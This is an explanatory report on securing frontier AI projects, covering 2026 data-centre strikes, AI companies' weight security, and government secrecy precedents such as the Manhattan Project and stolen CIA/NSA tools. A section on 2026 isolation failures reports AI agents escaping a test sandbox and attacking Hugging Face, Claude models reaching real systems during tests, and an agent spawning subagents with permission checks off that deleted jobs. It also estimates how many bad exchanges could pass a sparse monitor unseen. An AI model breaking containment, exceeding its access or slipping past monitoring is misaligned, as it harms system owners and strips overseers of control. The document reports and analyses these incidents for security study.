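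The length of the delay is even less certain. In 2012 the New York Times reported that Obama administration officials estimated it at 18 months to two years. Other experts, inside and outside the government, were sceptical because Iran's enrichment had recovered. Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher at King's College London, argued in 2013 that the evidence of serious damage was inconclusive and that the attack might have helped Iran by prompting it to improve its security. The delay cannot be measured directly because nobody knows how fast Iran would have progressed without the attack.

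Natanz shows that state ownership, armed guards and an air gap can all fail against an attacker who reaches the contractors. It is an imperfect guide to AI, because Iran was under sanctions and running unreliable machines, whereas the owner of an AI data centre can ask the manufacturers for help. An AI project can also resume training from a checkpoint, while a broken centrifuge is lost. But controllers similar to those at Natanz run the power and cooling in data centres, and Harris and Harris consider them an underappreciated target.

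### Data centres hit in 2026

In early March 2026, a few days after the Iran war began, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, confirmed that drones had directly hit two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone had landed near one in Bahrain and damaged it. AWS reported structural damage, disrupted power, and water damage from firefighting, according to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026). AWS first estimated that restoring power and connectivity would take at least a day.

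Six months later, some of the sites were still unavailable. The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reports that disruption to a second group of data centres in April had made AWS's whole Bahrain region unavailable. In September AWS announced that it could not restore access there or in one of its three zones in the UAE. Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports that some customers permanently lost data. Most customers had been able to resume work elsewhere by using backups or copying data that was still accessible, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026).

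AWS divides each region into at least three separate zones so that one can take over if another loses a building, but the zones are all within 100 kilometres of each other, as WTOP News' *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) explains. That distance protects against a fire or a local power cut, but not against a war that reaches several zones.

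On 8 October 2026 the Russian technology company Yandex confirmed that a drone attack had caused a fire at its Sasovo data centre and forced it to suspend operations there. Sasovo houses tens of thousands of servers and two of the three supercomputers that Yandex uses to develop its AI model. The company did not know whether it could restore the equipment and had not said whether the supercomputers were damaged, according to Cyprus Mail's *Russia’s Yandex says unclear whether data centre can be restored* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers* judged that the supercomputers had probably not survived, a guess based on the size of the fire.

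It's also unclear whether the drones were aimed at the data centre, which shares its site with a machine-tool factory that supplies Russia's defence industry. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack* could not establish which was the target. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* reports that Ukraine took out three Yandex data centres, but Yandex's statements on 8 October concerned only Sasovo.

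A Russian attack on 23 September destroyed a Kyiv data centre belonging to the web-hosting company MiroHost. The company's president said that capacity it had reserved in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia limited the disruption to about one customer in 20 (Stokel-Walker, *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?*). A frontier AI project would find it much harder to relocate its work. Websites can move to ordinary servers in another country, but few places have 100,000 spare AI processors wired together for a single training run.

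As far as is publicly known, none of these sites was training a frontier model. The attacks show that drones can put large commercial data centres out of use for months, but not how much a strike would delay a leading AI project. They also don't confirm the $20,000 claim, because they were military operations in wartime.

### What companies and states can do about it

The comparison below rests on legal powers and normal practice.

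| | Company | State |
|---|---|---|
| Siting | Goes where it can get power, land and network links | Can use remote or military land, but needs the same power and links |
| Guards | Private guards, fences and cameras, with help from local police | Soldiers or guards with security clearances |
| Air defence | Can shield equipment and detect drones | Can also jam drones or shoot them down |
| Suppliers | Can order early, pay more and demand information | Can also put its orders first by law and pay for new factories |
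| Construction | Often fast once it has power | Can waive some rules, but vetting and public purchasing cause delays |

Harris and Harris recommend building on open land in the middle of the United States, far from cities. Spies would find it harder to watch or infiltrate such a site, and an attack would hurt fewer people nearby. A company could also do this if it could get enough electricity. The UAE is considering spreading a planned AI data centre over several locations and using underground or blast-resistant buildings. Spreading a project out limits the damage from a single strike, but the sites then depend on long cables that the owner must also protect.

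A company's guards are meant to stop intruders. In the United States, local police would probably be the first to respond to a serious threat, and they might know little about the site. Companies can put screens around generators and ventilation equipment, an analyst at the Uptime Institute, a data centre research group, told Stokel-Walker. But aviation law generally forbids companies to jam or shoot down a drone without official permission.

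A state has more weapons than a company, but no state can protect every valuable building. Russia has extensive air defences and still failed to prevent the fire at Sasovo. A government could also send soldiers to defend a private data centre without taking it over. State ownership might make a site a more attractive target, especially if rivals saw the project as a weapon or used the threat of sabotage to deter it.

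States have a clearer advantage with suppliers. The Defense Production Act lets the US government require companies to fill its orders first, which could shorten the wait for a transformer. The government could also use this power to help a private project. In either case, moving whole supply chains out of China would still take years.

Neither government nor industry always builds faster. Energy specialists told Harris and Harris that a large gas power plant took five to seven years to build, but could take just over two without delays from permits and supply shortages. In December 2024, US Department of Energy officials told them that nobody could assemble more than a gigawatt of power in one place within the next couple of years. Harris and Harris disagreed and estimated that three to five gigawatts was possible, pointing to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which had quickly opened a data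 centre in Memphis by bringing in gas turbines. A government could exempt its own project from environmental rules, but it could also exempt a company's.

### Why security is hard to add later

Companies that build for speed use standard layouts and whatever equipment they can get soonest. Some weaknesses, such as an unshielded generator, are cheap to fix afterwards, but others are part of the building. To stop spies from reading signals that computers leak, designers may need to keep servers away from walls and air ducts, shield whole rooms and replace copper cables with optical fibre. Several teams told Harris and Harris that their early findings showed no existing data centre could be brought up to the highest level of security. A security expert who works with AI companies estimated that even SL4 would take at least 18 months to two years, and thought that SL5 would almost certainly require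 new buildings. These experts are unnamed too, but their view is consistent with the physical changes described above.

Fixing a building that was compromised during construction can be expensive. The United States began building a new embassy in Moscow in 1979 with Soviet workers and materials, and American inspectors later found listening devices built into the structure. The US government eventually removed the top floors and rebuilt them with American workers and materials. The embassy did not open until 2000.

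A new government data centre would avoid the problems of an old building, but it would still need processors, transformers and cooling equipment. South Korea's state-backed project plans to spend most of its budget on Nvidia processors, which private companies also use. In the United States, a state-run project would probably rely on TSMC for processors and on the same few transformer manufacturers as private companies. It could inspect the parts more thoroughly and involve intelligence agencies in designing new ones. One former military security specialist told Harris and Harris that he wouldn't consider AI chips safe from hostile states unless the NSA or CIA had helped design them. But new chips take years to design and make, so a government that wanted to start training soon would have to use chips already on sale.

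## How secure the AI companies are and what holds them back

Nobody has published a full assessment of any AI company's security. The public evidence consists of ratings passed to journalists, the companies' own statements and several incidents in 2026. Much of it concerns Anthropic, partly because the company publishes long reports on its own risks.

### OpenAI and Anthropic at about SL3

In late 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level at which a company should be able to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. It cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters, in a story carried by Daily Sabah, said it could not verify the report and that neither company had immediately responded to its questions.

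Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council staff member who has examined security practices at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the Financial Times that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" and that this was well below what they would need against a state as capable as China (Gupta, *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*). She added that the isolation, supplier checks and access limits needed for stronger protection could slow the companies' work on their models. Anne Neuberger, the former NSA official who described the agency's reforms after Snowden, said the companies could do a lot more and should be required to. Anthropic replied that it had invested significantly in protecting its weights and that the problem required continued cooperation between companies and governments.

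Outsiders can't see who carried out the assessments, when, or which of RAND's requirements the companies failed to meet. But the rating fits an earlier estimate by Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022 and now runs Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish guessed that most leading developers were between SL2 and SL3. If both estimates are right, the two companies have risen by at most one level in more than two years.

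SL4 is meant to stop the ordinary state operations that the top cyber powers can mount in large numbers, so a company at SL3 relies partly on those states choosing other targets. An SL3 rating may also offer less protection than it did in 2024. In a September 2026 report on misuse of its models, Anthropic (2026) wrote that AI had collapsed the gap in labour and tools between well-funded state operations and individual attackers. If that is right, a criminal gang can now do some of what RAND expected only of states, and a company has to improve its defences to stay at the same level.

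### What Anthropic concedes

Anthropic matches its safeguards to the abilities of its models, using its own scale of AI Safety Levels (ASL). According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, the ASL-3 protections for model weights are meant to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. Anthropic doesn't claim to stop sophisticated insiders, or states that combine several zero-days in one attack. It added that no frontier developer could yet stop these attackers.

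This admission is better evidence than the unnamed sources in the Financial Times, since Anthropic knows its own systems and has little reason to make them sound weaker than they are. Anthropic's statement about other developers is weaker evidence because the company can't inspect their systems.

The exclusion of sophisticated insiders may also explain why someone would rate Anthropic just below SL3, since RAND's SL3 covers insiders as well as criminals. Until May 2025 Anthropic's policy excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees whom a foreign state had recruited or coerced. It then widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, which Anthropic (2026) describes as a minor revision. The company put the ASL-3 standard into force later that month. The timing suggests that Anthropic would have struggled to meet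 the old wording, but the change doesn't show that it removed any defences. When it announced that the ASL-3 protections were active, Anthropic said it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders.

Anthropic lists ten controls on its weights:

| Purpose | Controls |
|---|---|
| Slow down a theft | Limits on outgoing data |
| Stop one person acting alone | Approval by two people for access to the weights |
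| Make stolen passwords less useful | Physical security keys; checks on which device is connecting; hourly logins for powerful cloud accounts; refusal of sensitive operations from unapproved locations |
| Block hostile software | Machines that run only approved programs |
| Contain and notice intruders | Separate network segments; restrictions on cloud storage locations; central monitoring for unusual activity |

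Several of these controls resemble RAND's recommendations for SL3. It is hard to tell how well they work, because Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten, then redacted the caveats and did not identify the six. The redaction is sensible, since a list of weak points would help a thief, but it leaves outsiders with little more than the names of the controls.

Anthropic expects securing its model weights to get harder for three reasons. It is adding computing power from more providers, some with weaker security than others, which gives attackers more places to try. AI models are also improving faster than defences. Finally, as the company checks customers more closely and makes distillation more difficult, stealing the weights becomes comparatively more attractive to anyone who wants the model without its safeguards.

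### What the other companies have said

Google told the NTIA in 2024 that threats to disrupt or steal its models were growing, according to Ferra.ru's *Google и др. раскритиковали за слабую защиту ИИ*. Google said it had a strong security team and was setting up an expert committee to govern access to the models. Around the same time, OpenAI announced a board safety committee and published some details of how it protected the systems it used to train its models.

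Later policies include commitments that are slightly easier to compare with RAND's levels. In its August 2025 risk management framework, xAI wrote that its security could stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models. That would be close to SL3, but it is xAI's assessment of itself. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework recommended SL4 for models that could fully automate the work of an AI research team. In its framework from the same month, Meta promised to protect its most dangerous class of model from theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. The commercial condition gives Meta a lot of discretion. None of these documents is an independent measurement, and the companies may have changed their defences since.

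### Isolation failures in 2026

Reaching SL4 or SL5 depends on isolating systems and knowing when the isolation fails. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack, in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to share models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

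The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the company's technical report on the incident.

Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that a misconfigured test environment run by another company had let the models reach the internet. The earliest incident went unnoticed for about three months. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that nothing in the company's reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught the problem.

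Two other failures at Anthropic were more ordinary. In one, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software use a model. They then used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable. In the other, an employee gave an agent a broad task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic wasn't logging the employee's AI use. Old instructions caused the agent to start further agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of those agents deleted a large number of other jobs.

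| Incident | Time before the company knew | How it found out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | About a week after the attack ended | It investigated after Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| Claude models enter real systems during tests | About three months for the earliest | It reviewed its records after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Contractors misuse an API key | Several weeks | Someone outside the company tipped it off |
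| An agent deletes other jobs | Not public | People noticed the damage |

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* makes clear that nobody took weights through the API key. Test environments and contractors' platforms may also have weaker protection than the systems that store a company's weights. But in all four cases the company learned of the problem from an outsider or from visible damage, and a careful spy would try to avoid alerting outsiders or causing visible damage.

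Anthropic monitors how its staff and agents use its models, but it checks only some of the traffic. The blogger at ai.rud.is reports that the incidents behind Anthropic's higher estimate of misalignment risk took place on a channel where its monitor reads 0.2 per cent of exchanges. If the monitor chooses exchanges at random, an agent would have to produce about 350 bad ones before the monitor had an even chance of reading one. This monitor looks for misbehaving AI systems, and Anthropic watches access to the weights separately.

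### Known thefts and what the silence means

On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley and is the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' China committee, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). He asked them for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile party to access their weights, and for details of their defences. He warned that China could erase the American lead in AI by stealing one advanced model. Alper reports in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that the companies did not immediately comment, and notes that few cases of stolen weights are known.

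The known cases are mostly leaks. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model, and within about a week someone posted them online for anyone to download. In January 2024 a version of a model from the French company Mistral appeared on Hugging Face, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of an early customer. The public knows about these cases because the people responsible published the files, whereas an intelligence service that stole a model would keep quiet about it.

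Other secrets have been stolen or leaked. Linwei Ding took Google's designs for AI hardware. In early 2023 a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details of its technology from staff discussions. OpenAI told its employees, but the public learned of the breach only in July 2024, from the New York Times. Documents about an unreleased Anthropic model leaked in March 2026 (Curry, 2026, *Leaked Anthropic AI Model Raises ‘Unprecedented’ Security Concerns*). None of these incidents is known to have exposed the weights of a frontier model.

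A lack of reported thefts is reassuring only if thefts usually come to light. Suppose someone thinks, before checking the news, that there is a 20 per cent chance that a state stole a company's weights last year. Finding no reports should lower that estimate to about 2 per cent if nine in ten thefts become public, but only to about 18 per cent if one in ten does.

State thefts are probably closer to the second case. Ladish points out that most names on target lists leaked from the NSA never appeared in public reports of attacks. To disclose a theft, a victim has to notice it, work out what the thief took and decide to announce it. A company worried about its customers or share price may prefer not to.

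Some evidence suggests that the companies' model weights have not been stolen. A stolen model that many people used would be fairly easy to recognise, and Chinese companies are still paying to distil American models, which they would have much less reason to do if they had the weights. But an intelligence agency could keep a stolen model for its own use.

### Why companies spend too little

Much of the harm from the theft of a model would fall on people other than the company's owners. As an invented example, suppose a security programme costs $1 billion a year and cuts the yearly chance of theft from 20 per cent to 5 per cent. If a theft would cost the company $5 billion in lost business, the programme saves it an average of $750 million a year, which is less than the programme costs. If the theft would also do $20 billion of damage to everyone else, the total saving averages $3.75 billion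 a year, and the programme is well worth having. The gap between the company's loss and the total harm could be very large for a model that helps people build weapons or attack infrastructure.

Competition also discourages spending on security. If a company spent a third of its budget on security, a rival with the same budget and almost no security could spend about 50% more on chips and researchers. Isolation slows research as well. If stricter controls made a company's research a fifth slower, it would fall behind by about two and a half months each year and lose a six-month lead in two and a half years.

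A theft could wipe out a company's lead in a day, so a company that expected one would pay for protection out of self-interest. But managers have few confirmed thefts to judge the danger by, while they see the delays from slow approvals every week.

Anthropic gives a similar reason for loosening its commitments. Its earlier policy required it to reduce the risks from its models whatever its rivals did. Anthropic dropped that approach in February 2026, citing a "collective action problem". It argued that the overall danger depends on several developers, and that one that paused to add safeguards might be overtaken. The new policy separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, the recommendations for the industry include SL4 and protection against insiders, including the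 chief executive. Anthropic says it can't commit to them unconditionally on its own.

The argument is reasonable for one company, but every developer can make it, and if they all do, nobody moves first. It is also weaker for security than for a pause. A company benefits from keeping its weights away from rivals even if those rivals don't secure their own, whereas a company that pauses gives up progress and gets nothing in return unless others pause too.

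### The time and cost of SL5

Estimates of what the highest level would take are rough, and most are at least a year old.

| Estimate | Who made it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Up to five years of research and development for SL5 | RAND, as cited by Ladish in 2024 | RAND's study of how to secure weights |
| About a third of the budget of an AI company or division for SL5 | Ladish, 2024 | His own guess, which he called poorly calibrated |
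| At least 18 months to two years for SL4, and almost certainly new buildings for SL5 | An unnamed security expert quoted by Harris and Harris, 2025 | Experience of working with AI companies |

If the five years began in 2024, SL5 would be ready in about 2029, provided somebody worked on it throughout. Ladish hoped the estimate was too long. He thinks the problem needs money and engineering rather than a scientific breakthrough, which makes it one of the more solvable problems in AI safety.

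The budget figure needs more caution, because Ladish did not break it down into buildings, staff and equipment, and he gave it before the companies' spending on data centres grew to its present size. Some costs, such as guards and shielded rooms, rise with the number of sites. Others, such as designing a secure device to hold the weights, can be paid once for all sites, so they take a smaller share of a bigger budget. As a starting point, Anthropic said in its October 2024 policy that it expected its ASL-3 standard to occupy roughly 5 to 10 per cent of its employees. SL5 would also slow the other employees down, which a security budget won't show.

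### What companies do well

The weights are among the most valuable things an AI company owns, so it has a strong commercial reason to protect them. Ladish thinks this could take companies to SL3 and some to SL4, but he doubts it would take any to SL5. In 2022 he was one of two part-time members of Anthropic's security team. By early 2024 the team had a few dozen people, under a leader with long experience at Google, and was due to double. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had moved some of its technology to offline computers, added fingerprint checks and blocked internet connections that staff had not specifically approved.

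Strong controls can also have benefits that don't show up in a rating. To limit outgoing data, Anthropic first had to find out how data left its systems, and it says this helped it detect and respond to threats. The company is also researching what it calls "moonshot" security projects. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that these projects aim for unprecedented protection against the world's best-resourced attackers, and that the weights remain at ASL-3 for now.

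Companies can fix a known problem quickly. Anthropic cut off the contractors' access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the flaw the same day. Its engineers built the systems and can change them without waiting for a public contract. Companies can also use a new model to search their own software for flaws before anyone outside has access to the model. This helps most against the digital routes to theft, and much less against a recruited employee or a compromised supplier.

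Fast repair helps less against theft than against most other attacks. A company can restore a damaged service or replace a stolen password, but it can't get stolen weights back. Ninety minutes is also long enough to steal them if nothing limits data transfers. Copying the two-terabyte model in the earlier example would take less than half an hour over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection.

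## How well governments protect their own secret projects

A government that ran a frontier AI project could protect it with tools that no company can buy. The evidence on how well those tools work comes from other secret programmes and from ordinary government offices, most of them American.

### What a state has that a company lacks

| Tool | What the state can do | Nearest thing a company has |
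|---|---|---|
| Classified networks | Run separate computers, links and encryption devices, cut off from the internet | Private networks, most of which still reach the internet somewhere |
| SCIFs | Build and certify guarded rooms to a common standard | Secure rooms of its own design |
| Counterintelligence | Follow suspects, tap their phones with legal authority and run double agents | Investigators who can search company devices and accounts |
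| Knowledge of enemy operations | Read rivals' messages and recruit people inside their spy agencies | Warnings that agencies choose to share |
| Criminal penalties | Prosecute people for disclosing secrets | Dismissal and lawsuits, or a request that prosecutors act |
| Armed protection | Post soldiers and air defences | Private guards |

Knowledge of enemy operations is probably the hardest of these tools to replace. An agency that reads a rival's messages can learn that a project has a spy before anyone on the project suspects it. American investigators found the most damaging known spy in the Manhattan Project this way.

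Penalties can be far heavier for leaking state secrets than for stealing a company's. In 2024 a court sentenced Joshua Schulte, a programmer who had given CIA hacking tools to WikiLeaks, to 40 years in prison, partly for unrelated crimes. Linwei Ding got less than a year for taking Google's files. But a trial can reveal what the government wants to hide. During the war, Clarence Hiskey, a scientist on the atomic bomb project, was suspected of spying. The historian Harvey Klehr told Pruitt that officials didn't want Hiskey arrested because charges would have exposed the project. Instead, the Army called him up and posted him elsewhere.

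SCIFs protect against eavesdropping as well as intruders. AI Frontiers describes facilities with thick concrete walls, sometimes underground, and zones where nobody may carry a phone, camera or fitness tracker. But most SCIFs are offices or meeting rooms. A training site with 100,000 processors needs a much larger building and a steady flow of technicians and spare parts, so a government would have to adapt its rules to a kind of site it has little experience running.

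### How an air-gapped network works

The US government has several classified networks. SIPRNet carries material up to the secret level, and JWICS carries top-secret intelligence. Each connects buildings in many countries, so the air gap separates the whole network from the internet, not just a single room. Staff generally use a different computer for each network. Approved devices encrypt data before it travels between buildings, so someone who taps a cable gets only scrambled text.

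An air-gapped network still needs contact with the outside world, and data cross the gap in several ways:

- Staff bring in software updates and new information. They check the files on a separate machine, then carry them across on a disc or send them through a data diode, a device whose hardware lets data travel in only one direction.
- Reports and other results go out. They may pass through a guard, a computer that checks each file's type, labels and hidden contents, and a person may have to approve the transfer.
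- Suppliers deliver new machines, and engineers bring equipment to repair old ones.
- People read the material, print it and remember it.

Attackers and insiders have moved malicious code and data across air gaps. In 2008 someone plugged an infected flash drive into a US military laptop in the Middle East, and the malicious code spread to classified networks. William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, disclosed the case two years later. In 2010 the Army analyst Chelsea Manning copied hundreds of thousands of documents from SIPRNet, some of them onto a disc labelled as music, and gave them to WikiLeaks. The Stuxnet worm also crossed an air gap, probably with help from suppliers' staff.

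A data diode, which lets data flow in only one direction, only partly protects an AI project. A thief can't send the weights out over an inbound link, but a saboteur can still use it to send in poisoned text. An outbound link blocks incoming sabotage but leaves the project open to theft. A project has to bring in training data and get results out, so it needs both kinds of link, with careful checks on each.

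Isolated networks can also fail without an attack. *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (Volz, Pager and Barnes) reports that the NSA's internal classified network went down for days in November 2026, and that officials said a cyberattack was not the cause. Isolation may slow repairs because outside engineers can't log in to help.

### Spies inside the Manhattan Project

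The Manhattan Project is the best-documented example of a government trying to keep a large new technology secret. At its peak it employed nearly 129,000 people. Its leaders handed the work to the Army in 1942, partly because they thought the Army could best enforce what the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* calls a foolproof system of security. The project eventually had eleven branch intelligence offices across the United States, and one undercover agent worked as a hotel clerk for more than two years.

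These agents investigated more than 1,500 leaks, about 100 suspected cases of espionage and about 200 suspected cases of sabotage, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*. Most of the leaks were careless. In 1943 several clergymen in the South gave sermons about the energy in uranium 235, and investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college.

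The Manhattan Project's security system kept Germany and Japan out. It also stopped some Soviet attempts to recruit people, according to the US Energy Department's history *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (OSTI). In 1943 officials learned that Soviet agents were approaching physicists at the University of California, Berkeley. They watched the physicists and, where possible, had them drafted and assigned to other work.

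At least four spies got into Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had been spying since late 1941, arrived with a group of British scientists. British officials had cleared him despite his Communist past, and the Americans accepted their word. At Los Alamos he worked on implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium to set off a nuclear explosion. He gave sketches of the plutonium bomb to a courier, Harry Gold, according to the laboratory's page *Spies*.

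Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist, offered his services to the Soviet Union in November 1944. His information about implosion was less detailed than Fuchs's but helped Soviet scientists check what Fuchs had told them. David Greenglass, an Army machinist who worked on implosion, sent information through his wife to his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg. Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass did not know about each other's spying.

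Isolation failed because people could leave the site. Fuchs met Gold in Santa Fe, and Gold collected material from Greenglass in Albuquerque. Compartmentalization did not protect the implosion design because the men leaking it were working on it themselves. Watching for odd behaviour did not help much either. Fuchs wrote in his confession that he had divided his mind into two compartments, one for his friendships and the other for his spying, and his colleagues were astonished when they learned of it.

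*Why spy?* (Wellerstein, 2015) notes that the Manhattan Project's security forces listened to phone calls and read mail but caught none of the spies at Los Alamos. After the war, American codebreakers exposed Fuchs by decrypting Soviet messages in an operation called Venona, and he confessed in January 1950. He led investigators to his courier, Gold, who led them to Greenglass. Hall had used a different courier and admitted nothing. The government did not want to reveal Venona in court, so it did not prosecute him.

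Security also competed with speed. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, recalled that "speed of accomplishment was paramount" in decisions about security, including clearances. In July 1943 he ordered officials to clear J. Robert Oppenheimer, the head of Los Alamos, despite his past links to Communists and a warning from an Army investigator. Most historians don't think Oppenheimer was a spy, so Groves was probably right about him. But the government was in a race and accepted a security risk to move faster, which is the same kind of trade-off that AI companies make now.

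Even very good vetting can let a spy into a large project. Suppose one in every 1,000 people who pass the checks is a spy. The chance that at least one spy has access to a secret is then about 5 per cent if 50 people have access, and about 95 per cent if 3,000 do. Los Alamos had four known spies among several thousand workers, so the assumed rate is plausible.

### How much time the spies saved

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test, using a nearly identical design. The US Department of Energy's Office of Scientific and Technical Information estimates that espionage probably brought forward the Soviet bomb by at least 12 to 18 months. In 1994 the Federation of American Scientists cited estimates of about two years.

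Wellerstein thinks it is hard to say how much time spying saved the Soviet bomb project. Soviet scientists did not fully trust the stolen information and repeated the work themselves. They also had to make their own plutonium, which was a much bigger job than designing the bomb. One to two years is a reasonable estimate, but nobody can test what would have happened without the spies.

Such losses continued after security was better established. In 1999 US intelligence agencies concluded that China had obtained classified American nuclear weapons information by spying, and that this had probably sped up its weapons programme. They couldn't determine how much of China's progress came from espionage and how much came from published research, contacts with foreign scientists and China's own work.

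### Stolen hacking tools

The theft of the CIA's hacking tools is the closest known parallel to a theft of model weights, because Schulte copied a large volume of files from an isolated network. He took the files in 2016, and WikiLeaks began publishing them in March 2017. An internal CIA report, parts of which Senator Ron Wyden released in 2020, put the loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The upper figure equals 17 copies of the two-terabyte model in the earlier example.

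According to the CIA's report, the causes were basic security failures. Staff shared administrator passwords, the network had no effective controls on removable drives, and most of the sensitive tools were not in separate compartments. The unit had put building new tools ahead of protecting them. This happened about three years after Snowden's leaks showed what a trusted insider could take. The report also said that if a rival state had stolen the tools and kept quiet, the CIA might still not have known.

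The NSA's loss did more damage to the public. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began releasing the agency's hacking tools online. One of them, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Windows. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, but many organisations had not installed it when an attack called WannaCry used the tool that May. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

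The public still does not know how the Shadow Brokers got the tools. Investigators found that an NSA contractor, Harold Martin, had taken home an estimated 50 terabytes of data over about two decades, but prosecutors did not charge him with giving any of it to others. His case alone suggests that the agency's controls could miss very large thefts for many years. As with model weights, nobody can recall hacking tools once copies are public.

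### The theft of vetting records

In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps records on government employees, discovered that hackers had stolen the results of background checks. The theft affected almost 22 million people, according to Identity Week's *OPM slammed in Congressional report on biometric leak*. The stolen data included the fingerprints of about 5.6 million of them.

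A 241-page report by the House oversight committee's staff blamed the breaches at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) on the agency's leaders and its outdated technology (Krebs on Security, 2016). Hackers first got into OPM's systems in July 2012, but the agency did not discover a breach until March 2014. While it was removing one group of intruders, it missed another. The report concluded that basic controls could have significantly delayed the theft and might have prevented it (quoted in FedSmith, *New Report Details the Extent of Damage Done by OPM Data Breaches*, 2016). The Republican majority led the investigation of an agency in a Democratic administration, so how it divided the blame should be read with some caution, but neither party disputed the scale of the loss.

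The report linked the breaches to two hacking groups, Axiom and Deep Panda, based on their software and methods, according to Federal News Network. Security companies associate both groups with China.

A spy could use the stolen records to recruit or blackmail people. Joel Brenner, a former senior lawyer at the NSA, called the data "a gold mine for a foreign intelligence service", according to Inverse. A state-run AI project would need similar vetting files on each of its researchers, which would create a new target. A rival that stole those files would know whom to approach and how.

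OPM's poor security is weak evidence of how well the NSA protects its best secrets. But a secret project also depends on many ordinary offices like OPM, such as those that hire staff, pay them and buy equipment. These offices use the same commercial software as everyone else. In 2025 hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint, a program for sharing documents, at more than 400 organisations. The victims included the agency that looks after American nuclear weapons, according to SC Media's *US intelligence site breached*.

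### The CIA and ODNI breach of November 2026

In November 2026 news organisations reported that hackers had got into an unclassified system used by the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees American spy agencies. Analysts use the system to search public and commercial information, such as social media and satellite images. The breach may also have exposed data from other agencies, including the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency.

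Officials said no classified information was involved and critical capabilities were unaffected. They did not disclose how the hackers got in, whether they copied anything, or who they were, according to IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Exposes System Used by US Spies To Track Social Media*. CNN reported early signs that the attack came from China, but it wasn't clear whether the Chinese government was involved. WSOC-TV's *Hackers breach CIA’s unclassified computer system* (2026) reports that the hackers may have used Artex, an AI hacking tool that a Chinese engineer made public in July.

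The breach is consistent with the air gap having worked, since the hackers reached a system that needs the internet and, as far as officials have said, nothing behind the gap. But activity on unclassified systems can still reveal secrets. A security adviser quoted by IBTimes UK said that analysts' searches could show what the agencies care about and what they don't know. Researchers at a state-run AI laboratory would leave a similar trail when they read public papers online.

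### Did Mythos break into classified systems?

On 11 June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, told a hearing that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He said he had heard this from General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and US Cyber Command. The remark spread widely online, often as a report that an AI model had hacked the NSA.

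Ten days later Shashank Joshi, defence editor of The Economist, said that he had quoted Warner accurately but that people were sharing the quotation without its context. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* reports that the model had been taking part in an authorised test. On 23 June an unnamed US official gave a more cautious account in Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The official said that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested the systems together and that Mythos had found certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time.

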